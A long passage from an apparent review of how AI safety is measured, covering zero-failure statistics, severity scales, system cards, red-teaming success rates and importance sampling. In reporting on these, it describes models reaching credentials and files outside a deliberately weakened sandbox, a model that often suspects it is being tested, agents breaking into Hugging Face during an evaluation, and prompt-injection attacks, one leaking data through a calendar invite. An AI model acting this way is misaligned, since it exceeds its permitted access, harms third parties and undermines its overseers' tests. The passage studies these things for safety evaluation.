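Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so the audit compares the suites' sizes and does not rank their quality. XSTest, the smallest suite, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither fits the audit well. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support similar safety claims.

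### Related prompts

All these calculations assume independent test cases, but test suites often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treats the ten wordings of a request alike. The test then amounts to 52 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the effective sample size. Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends calculating the reported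 limit from a model of the correlation itself.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found that prompts cluster by meaning in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, including three categories of HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. They then ran two small language models on four sets of attacks and concluded that the usual approach overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For a clean test of 520 prompts, that would put the upper limit between 0.75% and 3.2%. The estimate counts each cluster as a single prompt, which is cautious when a model treats the prompts in a cluster differently.

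When a test's questions are similar to each other, its effective sample size can be much smaller than its question count. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Its design effect is about 40, so its thousands of questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. It doesn't test safety, but a safety benchmark built from templates could have the same problem. If a model has no failures on 130 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 2.3%.

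Sampling several responses to each prompt doesn't add new prompts either, but it helps because language models choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts. A model may therefore often fail on a prompt that it handled safely in a test.

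Kaur found a published result that mixed the two units, prompts and responses. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the report.

Independence is also doubtful for systems that act continuously. A self-driving car's safety monitor, for example, makes one decision after another on the same stretch of road. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" for such decisions. They also show that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be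 cautious. Type also affects severity, since a monitor that brakes needlessly usually does less harm than one that misses a pedestrian.

### Test prompts and real requests

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test omits, the model could fail on all of them, so even after 520 prompts with no failures, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.6%. Testing more prompts of the original kind would not reduce the 2 percentage points that the omitted requests could contribute.

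Kaur compared the wording and meaning of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the two measures used, the benchmark prompts were 3.1 and 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so combining them does not make them representative of it.

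For ordinary use, this mismatch probably makes the benchmarks overstate the overall failure rate. If only one real request in 1,000 resembles an AdvBench prompt and the model never fails on the others, the upper limit falls from 5.7 million failures per billion uses to 5,700. The lower limit is valid only if both assumptions hold. This adjustment also matters less for the most severe harms, which may come mainly from deliberate attackers. Kaur's collection represents ordinary users, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

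### When a clean test is strong evidence

A modest test is enough to rule out common failures. A tester needs 36 cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 8% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1%. Seven of Kaur's eight suites have at least 299 cases. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the argument is sound for failures that are frequent or have a low enforced limit on the harm they can do.

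Prior knowledge can also justify a lower estimate than the rule of three gives. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old one.

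Few doctors would think the new agent that dangerous. Suppose they expected about the same risk as before and were 95% sure it was less than five times as high. Combining this prior with the results from the 167 patients by Bayes' rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11% and a mean of 0.022%. The result depends heavily on the prior. Even priors meant to express no opinion give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

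Winkler and colleagues argue that anyone calculating expected values should use the mean of the updated distribution. The 95% limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such limits together increases the pessimism. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the mean after 520 clean cases is 1/522, or 0.19%, a third of the upper limit. Using the mean reduces the required number of cases from about 3S/h to about S/h, which still grows in proportion to severity.

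Zhao and colleagues developed a method for assessors who cannot justify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a confidence that the system meets an ambitious target, and the method uses the least favorable distribution consistent with that statement. If the test shows no failures, that distribution allows only two failure rates, the target itself and one just above the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The table applies their formula to a hypothetical system. The aim is 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses, and the ambitious target is one failure in 100 million uses.

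| Confidence before the test that the system meets the target | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 94% | 195,000 |
| 95% | none |

The rule of three alone requires 3 million uses without a failure. An assessor with strong prior confidence in the system needs far fewer, while one who doubts it needs more. At 94% prior confidence, the test adds very little, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether that confidence was justified. For the lowest failure rates, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges, other evidence has to support very strong beliefs before any testing begins.

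For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or from the record of similar systems that passed the same checks. Developers of large language models have less evidence of this kind, though a spending cap in separate payment software is one example. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so a developer who updates a system often may never accumulate enough failure-free uses of any one version.

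## How benchmarks and developers' safety reports state harm

Outsiders learn how safe an AI model is mainly from benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers can run on many models, and from the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Most of these show how often the model fails. Some also include severity, usually as a few ordered levels or a separate judgment about catastrophic harm, but rarely as a number that a reader could multiply by the failure rate.

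### Severity levels in benchmarks

Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Fourteen of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative, but the gap between 210 and 14 is too large for coding errors to explain.

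Many graded benchmarks use a scale such as 1 to 5 without explaining how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose System X has 100 failures at level 3, while System Y has 98 at level 2 and two at level 5. Y looks safer because its average level is 2.06, compared with 3.0 for X. If each level means twice the harm of the level below, Y's failures are about 40% less harmful on average than X's. If each level means ten times the harm, Y's failures are about twice as harmful as X's, because the two at level 5 account for 95% of Y's total harm.

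Averaging the numbers assigned to severity levels assumes that the steps between levels are equal. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state whether the steps are equal, grow like a power law or mark catastrophic thresholds. They point to scales with an explicit basis, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine.

The format of the tests also limits what they can show about severity. In 143 of the 210 benchmarks, the tester sends the model one isolated message and grades the reply. Nobody acts on the reply, so the tester has to guess what it would have led to. The guess must also account for the model's ability. Yu and colleagues note that a newer model such as GPT-5 can be more dangerous than GPT-2 despite being better at everything, because GPT-2 could not produce a weapon design. If two models fail on the same share of prompts, the more capable one may still do more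 harm per failure.

Yu and colleagues weight their results for Claude 3 Haiku by how often each kind of request occurs, but this does not remove the problem. Per 100,000 queries, their formula gives about 1 harmful answer on self-harm, 150 on violence and extremism and 900 on sexual content. (The paper prints 1,150 for violence and extremism and 120 for sexual content, but those figures do not follow from its refusal rates and prevalences.) Harmful answers on sexual content are therefore about 800 times as common as those on self-harm. They do more harm in total only if a harmful answer on self-harm is less than 800 times as severe.

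Yu and colleagues do work through one example in money. They estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo would cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

- 3.6 million queries a year, of which about 1% are attempts to get around the model's safeguards;
- a failure rate of 0.6% on those attempts, taken from the benchmark HarmBench;
- legal action in about 0.2% of failures;
- damages of $31,591 per case.

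The first three lines give about 0.43 cases a year. Multiplying by the damages gives about $14,000, which the authors round to $10,000 and present as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

The damages figure, however, is an average on a logarithmic scale, which for a lognormal distribution is the median award, not the mean. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above it at about $2.9 million, which implies that the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 2.26. If awards are lognormal, their mean is then about $406,000, and the expected cost is about $175,000 a year, 13 times the figure in the example. Yu and colleagues treat very large awards as a separate, pessimistic scenario that raises the total by orders of magnitude, but an expected value should include those awards in the average.

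They also built a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with US teenagers. Experts weighted the four levels of urgency 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which makes the spacing between levels explicit. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave a below-standard response 12.5% of the time. The estimated monthly burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. They caution that the burden is a tool for setting priorities, not a count of injured people.

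### Attack success in red-teaming papers

Papers on red teaming rely on a single rate even more than benchmarks do. Of the 76 papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed, 21 report some kind of harm score, only five define harmfulness in their own terms, and 23 give no definition. Most take the line between success and failure from somebody else's dataset, classifier or grading prompt.

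The reviewers tested how much this matters by giving identical responses to eight evaluators that the papers use. Of the 520 responses that one attack drew from Meta's Llama 3 8B, one classifier counted 10 as successful attacks (1.9%), another counted 40 (7.7%), and a human reader, one of the reviewers, counted 26. The two classifiers also disagreed about whether Llama 3 was more vulnerable than its predecessor, Llama 2. Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable by the stricter classifier's count and less than half as vulnerable by the looser one's, while the human reader found little difference.

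The looser classifier flagged 34 responses to Llama 3 prompts that the human reader had not counted, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A severity score based on conversation topic would have placed these harmless refusals among the worst failures. Most of what the stricter classifier missed was misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews, where the harm depends on whether anyone would believe the text.

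Published results often omit severity grades. One evaluator in the comparison rated each response from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The ratings were a rough measure of severity, but each rate shows only the share of responses that met its threshold.

A stricter definition of failure lowers p, the probability of failure, but usually raises the mean severity of the remaining failures. If the extra cases counted under the looser definition do no harm, expected harm is the same under both. An analyst who multiplied the looser classifier's failure rate by the mean severity of the failures the stricter one flagged could therefore overstate expected harm fourfold. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. A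 model acting as judge scored 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a manual check found no usable harmful content in any of them.

### Failure rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's cards give a "harmless response rate", the share of harmless replies to requests that violate the company's usage policy. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) gives rates of 98.76% (± 0.29) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43) for Claude Opus 4, on English prompts only. If the margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, they correspond to about 5,500 responses per model.

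Five thousand responses measure the failure rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which is enough to be confident that Opus 4.1 failed less often on these prompts, at 1.24% against 2.73%. The margin of error does not account for how severe the failures were. If Opus 4.1's remaining failures were on average 2.2 times as severe, expected harm on the same prompts would be unchanged.

Later models mostly scored higher, until Anthropic released a much more capable one. The table converts the rates into failures. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the appendix to that model's card.

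| Model | Harmless response rate | Failures per 10,000 prohibited requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 273 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 216 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Anthropic changes the prompts between releases. For example, it added a category on illegal drugs for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on the same scope of tests, so Mythos Preview failed nearly three times as often. Mythos Preview was also more capable, and the harm from a failure may grow with capability.

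The commentary on Opus 4.5 calls the test "saturated" at 99.78%, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. That is fair as a description of the rate, but 22 failures in 10,000 requests is still more than twice the failure rate of the hypothetical Model B (10 in 10,000). Half of Model B's expected harm came from the worst 1 in 2,000 of its failures.

Breaking the rate down by subject adds some information about severity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the single-turn harmless rate fell slightly compared with Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A reader who thinks a bad answer about biological weapons is far worse than one about drugs might regard these results as an improvement, although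 the single-turn rate fell. An overall rate weights each category only by the number of prompts it contains.

Some of Anthropic's tests also grade results more finely or single out the most damaging actions. For election questions, Anthropic compared how many "failed and borderline" responses Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor gave. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit over thousands of simulated scenarios and reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Reversibility is one of the more useful severity criteria because a tester can usually judge it from the action alone, without estimating a loss in dollars.

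Tests of AI agents produce a different kind of rate. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model. It counted how often each model used credentials or files that the company had placed outside the sandbox.

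| Model | Share of scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The difference between the last two models could be chance, because with 1,800 scenarios per model the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 percentage points. Most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so the rates measure how a model behaves under strong temptation and do not predict how often it would break out in ordinary work. Opening one off-limits file also counts the same as using a stolen password to change something important.

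Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test, except for Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real behavior harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% is too low, and running more scenarios of the same kind would not correct it.

### Capability thresholds

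Developers do consider catastrophic harm, but usually apart from the failure rates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, sets thresholds for what a model would enable people to do. For chemical and biological weapons there are two:

- a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon;
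- a model has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, and released both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 with expanded biological safeguards.

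These thresholds concern the severity of the worst outcomes, not a model's average failure rate. If a model truly cannot replace a weapons expert, that inability is an enforced limit on harm, like a spending cap in payment software. But the inability is hard to establish. An engineer can check a spending cap in the code, whereas the case that a model falls short of CB-2 rests on tests that a different prompt, better tools or more time might overturn.

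The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows which result would count as crossing the CB-2 threshold. In exercises with Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The blogger agrees that the model is below CB-2, but doubts that this kind of testing would show when a model crosses it.

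A similar dispute concerns research on AI itself. Anthropic stated for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development work for a sustained period. The blogger thezvi objects to a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a more advanced internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. Because the range spans 2, giving the estimate would tell readers more than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the pace has doubled.

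Anthropic also judges the overall risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, causes a catastrophe. With Mythos 5.1 it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because a handful of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Its stated reason did not include the failure rates in the card. One would expect a few real events to change the judgment when the largest harms are too rare for routine tests to detect.

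Expected harm can't be calculated from a word like "low." If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a probability of one in a million means one expected death and a probability of one in 10,000 means 100, but many readers would call both probabilities low. The thresholds and risk ratings address the tail of severity, which the failure rates do not, but a reader cannot combine them with the rates into one figure or use them to compare two models with the same rating.

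Anthropic's cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also report that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Riegler and colleagues describe Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which scores each one from 0 to 4 depending on how much it adds to what an attacker can do, how broadly it works, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives a comparable result in a reasonable time. This scale is a much better basis for judging severity than whether the model refused. The strength of the evidence from finding no critical jailbreaks still depends on how many independent attempts there were and how good the attackers were.

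### A defense that may have made the worst cases worse

A failure rate and the severity of the failures can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found an example in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and files that contain an attacker's hidden instructions. AgentDojo records only whether the attacker succeeded. The paper graded each episode from 0 to 6 by the worst harmful action the agent completed.

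He compared runs of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without any defense and with "spotlighting", which marks off untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. With spotlighting, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the two highest levels rose from one to three.

| Worst action in the episode | No defense | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
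| Level 0: no harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| Level 3: irreversible, affecting only the user | 4 | 4 |
| Level 4: reaching another person or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| Level 5: giving someone else access | 0 | 1 |
| Level 6: a chain of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 |
| All episodes | 50 | 50 |

Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got through had become more dangerous, but the counts are far too small to support that. If the four episodes at levels 5 and 6 had fallen into the two groups by chance, at least three would have landed in the spotlighting group 31% of the time. The evidence that the success rate improved is also weak, because the difference is 24 successes against 20, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Only two of the attacker's five instructions could lead to level 6, so the evidence for that level is thinner still. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that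 the results at the top of the scale come from few episodes.

The table does show how much the comparison depends on the spacing of the levels. If each level means r times the harm of the one below, the two columns have equal total harm at r = 2. Spotlighting reduces harm when r is smaller and increases it when r is larger. At r = 10, the three worst episodes account for about 90% of the harm in the spotlighting column, and a single episode accounts for 77% in the other column. One more or one fewer such episode would change the conclusion. A tester faces the same difficulty with Model B's ten failures.

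A stricter defense removed the agent's access to dangerous tools, and the measured attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% across 55 episodes. In one of those episodes, the agent still sent the attacker's message to an outside address by inviting that address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defense. Even if all 55 episodes had been clean, the result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%.

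Owiredu-Ashley then asked three leading language models to grade 188 episodes. They matched his grades exactly in 86% to 97% of cases, but all three models graded every level 6 episode as level 4. There were only three such episodes, so the errors hardly affected the agreement statistics. Developers increasingly rely on language models to grade safety tests, and a grader with high average agreement may still be unreliable on the few cases that matter most for expected harm.

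### A training method that made failures milder

OpenAI's work on "safe completions" is a better-supported case, in which the severity of the remaining failures went down. The company used to train its models to refuse requests they judged malicious and answer the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a training method that scores the answer rather than the request. The reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by a safety score between 0 and 1, which is lower for worse policy violations.

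Severity therefore affects training directly, at least for mild and moderate violations. The penalty is capped, however, because a severe violation already receives zero reward and a catastrophic one cannot receive less.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 with its older model o3, though those two differ in many other ways. It ran the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. A grading model sorted the unsafe answers by harm, and in both comparisons the new model's unsafe answers were milder.

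The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers, 3.7% were of high harm and 11.0% of moderate harm, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its overall rate of moderately or highly harmful answers was lower than o3's by a factor of more than 2.9, the ratio of the two totals.

In the comparison of models that differed only in safety training, the two measures diverged in one category. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the model with the new training failed slightly more often than the model with the old training. The authors think the additional failures were probably less severe. Someone who looked only at the failure rate would have concluded that the new training made the model worse in this category.

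Human reviewers, who rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy, supported the main result. They judged 15% of o3's answers unsafe and 10% of GPT-5's, a drop of a third, while the share in the worst of their four categories fell by half. Between the two models that differed only in safety training, the unsafe share fell from 13% to 10%, about a quarter, and the share in the worst category fell by a third. In both comparisons, the most harmful answers fell by a larger proportion than unsafe answers overall.

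The evidence is limited because OpenAI tested its own method and a model did most of the grading. The top harm category also probably contains few answers. If a tenth of GPT-5's answers about biological risk were unsafe, 3.7% of those would be only two or three with one answer per prompt, or about nine with four. The category has no upper limit, so an answer that could help start an epidemic would count the same as any other high-harm answer. The results show that moderate and fairly serious failures became rarer, but they can't show what happened to failures too rare to appear in 620 prompts.

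### OpenAI's agents in March and July 2026

OpenAI's experience with its own AI agents in 2026 shows that a single event can differ greatly from what a large monitoring record suggests. In March, OpenAI disclosed the results of five months of monitoring the agents its staff use for coding, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. Out of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, or at most about one in 10,000. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as scheming.

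If those sessions were independent and the monitoring missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level events below about 3 in 10 million. Neither condition is certain. OpenAI said the monitoring had flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees can only report what they notice.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR counted about 700 of some 1,200 agents as participants in the attack. Counting failures by agent would give about 700 in 1,200, while counting by incident would give one, but the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

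The March figures covered staff using agents for ordinary coding, while the July agents were being tested on hacking tasks, so the break-in does not show that the March figures were wrong. Even tens of millions of internal coding sessions could not provide an estimate for agents in a cybersecurity test.

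## Methods for estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

A random sample of uses contains very few failures. Researchers mainly address this by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change, or by running a new model on a very large number of real conversations. Both methods improve the estimate of how often a system fails, but they do much less to improve the estimate of a failure's mean severity, the other factor in expected harm.

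### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws cases from a "proposal distribution" in which failures are common. Each case x then gets a weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. With cᵢ equal to 1 if case i is a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ.

Suppose one request in 1,000 to a medical chatbot concerns drug doses. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of these requests and to no others, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester runs 1,000 cases, half of them about doses.

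| | Dose requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each case | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected failures in 500 cases | 50 | 0 |
| Weighted failures | 0.1 | 0 |

Dividing the 0.1 weighted failures by 1,000 cases gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that rate. Random sampling would need about 526,000 cases to be as precise.

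The tester must know how common dose requests are in real use, because an error there carries over directly into the estimate. The proposal distribution must also be able to produce every kind of failure that occurs in real use. Suppose the chatbot also fails on every request in one rare language, which makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, and the tester's collection contains none. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000, but the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 with the same small standard error, and adding more cases from the same collection would not correct it.

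A proposal distribution that almost never produces a type of failure is nearly as bad as one that never does. If one test case in a million is in the rare language, each such case has a weight of 100. About 99.9% of tests with 1,000 cases include none and give an estimate of half the true rate. The rest give an estimate of about 10%, which is 500 times too high. Like the average severity of Model B, the estimate is correct on average but wrong in almost every test. Drawing half the cases from real use prevents the large overestimates, because no weight can then exceed 2, but a test of 1,000 cases would still have only a 5% chance of including the rare language.

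### Simulated cars and humanoids

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, brought this method to the safety testing of AI agents trained by machine learning. The appendix to the paper explains why heavy-tailed losses make random testing so expensive. If every loss lies between 0 and a, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the true average exceeds the observed one by less than ε once the number of cases reaches

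n = a² × ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

With a = 1 and both ε and δ at 0.05, about 600 cases are needed. The paper's example is a self-driving car for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million crash-free miles. If the benefit of one mile is the unit, a is 10^8, so the car needs 10^16 times as many one-mile trips, or about 6 × 10^18, which would take Americans about two million years to drive.

The required mileage is this large because the analyst knows only the largest possible loss. An analyst who already knew that crashes happen about once in 100 million miles would need about 10^11 miles, or two weeks of driving in the United States. But the crash rate is usually what analysts want to find out.

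The appendix also wrongly states that a system with failure probability p has more than a 50% chance of getting through 2/p random trials without a failure. By the paper's own formula, the chance of no failure in c/p trials is about e^(−c), which is 13.5% for c = 2. The chance is above 50% only for fewer than about 0.69/p trials. The argument still holds, because a 13.5% chance of missing a catastrophic failure is high.

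The experiments used two computer simulations, a racing car and a humanoid that has to stay upright. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail. The training data came from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed much more often. The test then favored starting conditions that the network rated as dangerous, and the results were weighted to correct for this uneven sampling.

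| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | hitting a wall | falling over |
| Random episodes per failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Targeted episodes per failure (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Random episodes for an estimate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Targeted episodes for the same estimate | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows are for 95% confidence. At one failure per 110,000 episodes, 510,000 random episodes include about 4.6 failures on average. There is a 6% chance of seeing at most one, which would put the estimate below a third of the true rate. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a reliable random test would have needed more episodes than the training did.

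Targeted testing also helped in choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the tester could not rank those 36. Targeted testing identified a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

The approach depends on the weaker agents failing in ways that resemble the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the network rates a dangerous start as safe, the estimate will often be too low. They could check their results by running the humanoid for 20 million random episodes in a simulator. A developer has no comparable check on a failure that a released model produces once in a billion uses.

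The method corrects the failure rate but ignores severity, counting every fall as 1 no matter how hard it is. That is enough for the car in the appendix, where every crash is assumed to do equal harm, but it would not be enough for real crashes, which range from a dented door to several deaths.

### Harmful answers to the same prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give a harmful answer when they receive the same prompt many times. They gave five small open models 313 harmful prompts, without trying to trick the models, and collected 10,000 answers to each prompt. For comparison, they collected one answer per prompt by choosing the most likely word at every step.

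| Model | Prompts with a harmful single answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 answers per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B fails on noticeably more of the prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, although a benchmark with one answer per prompt would rate the two models equally safe.

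Collecting 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They drew answers from a second model that produced harmful text more often. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, divided by the probability that the second model would. Importance sampling requires the second model to be able to produce every answer the original can. The results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

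The evidence for this accuracy is strongest for the less rare cases. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct answers per prompt, which would include one harmful answer on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000. They excluded prompts that produced no harmful direct answers. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

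In one study, researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 prompts, and the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one prompt, the estimated probability on Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but for a paraphrase it was 14%. Even with an accurate estimate for one wording, a developer therefore knows little about the risk when users ask the same thing differently.

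To get from single prompts to many users, Angell and colleagues estimated F(τ), the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a probability above 10%, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among 1,000 new ones is 63%. The researchers predicted this quantity well for a held-out 70% of their paraphrases. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every held-out prompt was a rewording of a request that was also in the other 30%. The result therefore does not show that the forecast would work for new kinds of request.

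This work corrects tests that sample one answer per prompt, but it does not measure severity. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it would help a malicious user. The researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful, so a useful answer about a fake passport and a useful answer about a weapon each count as one harmful answer.

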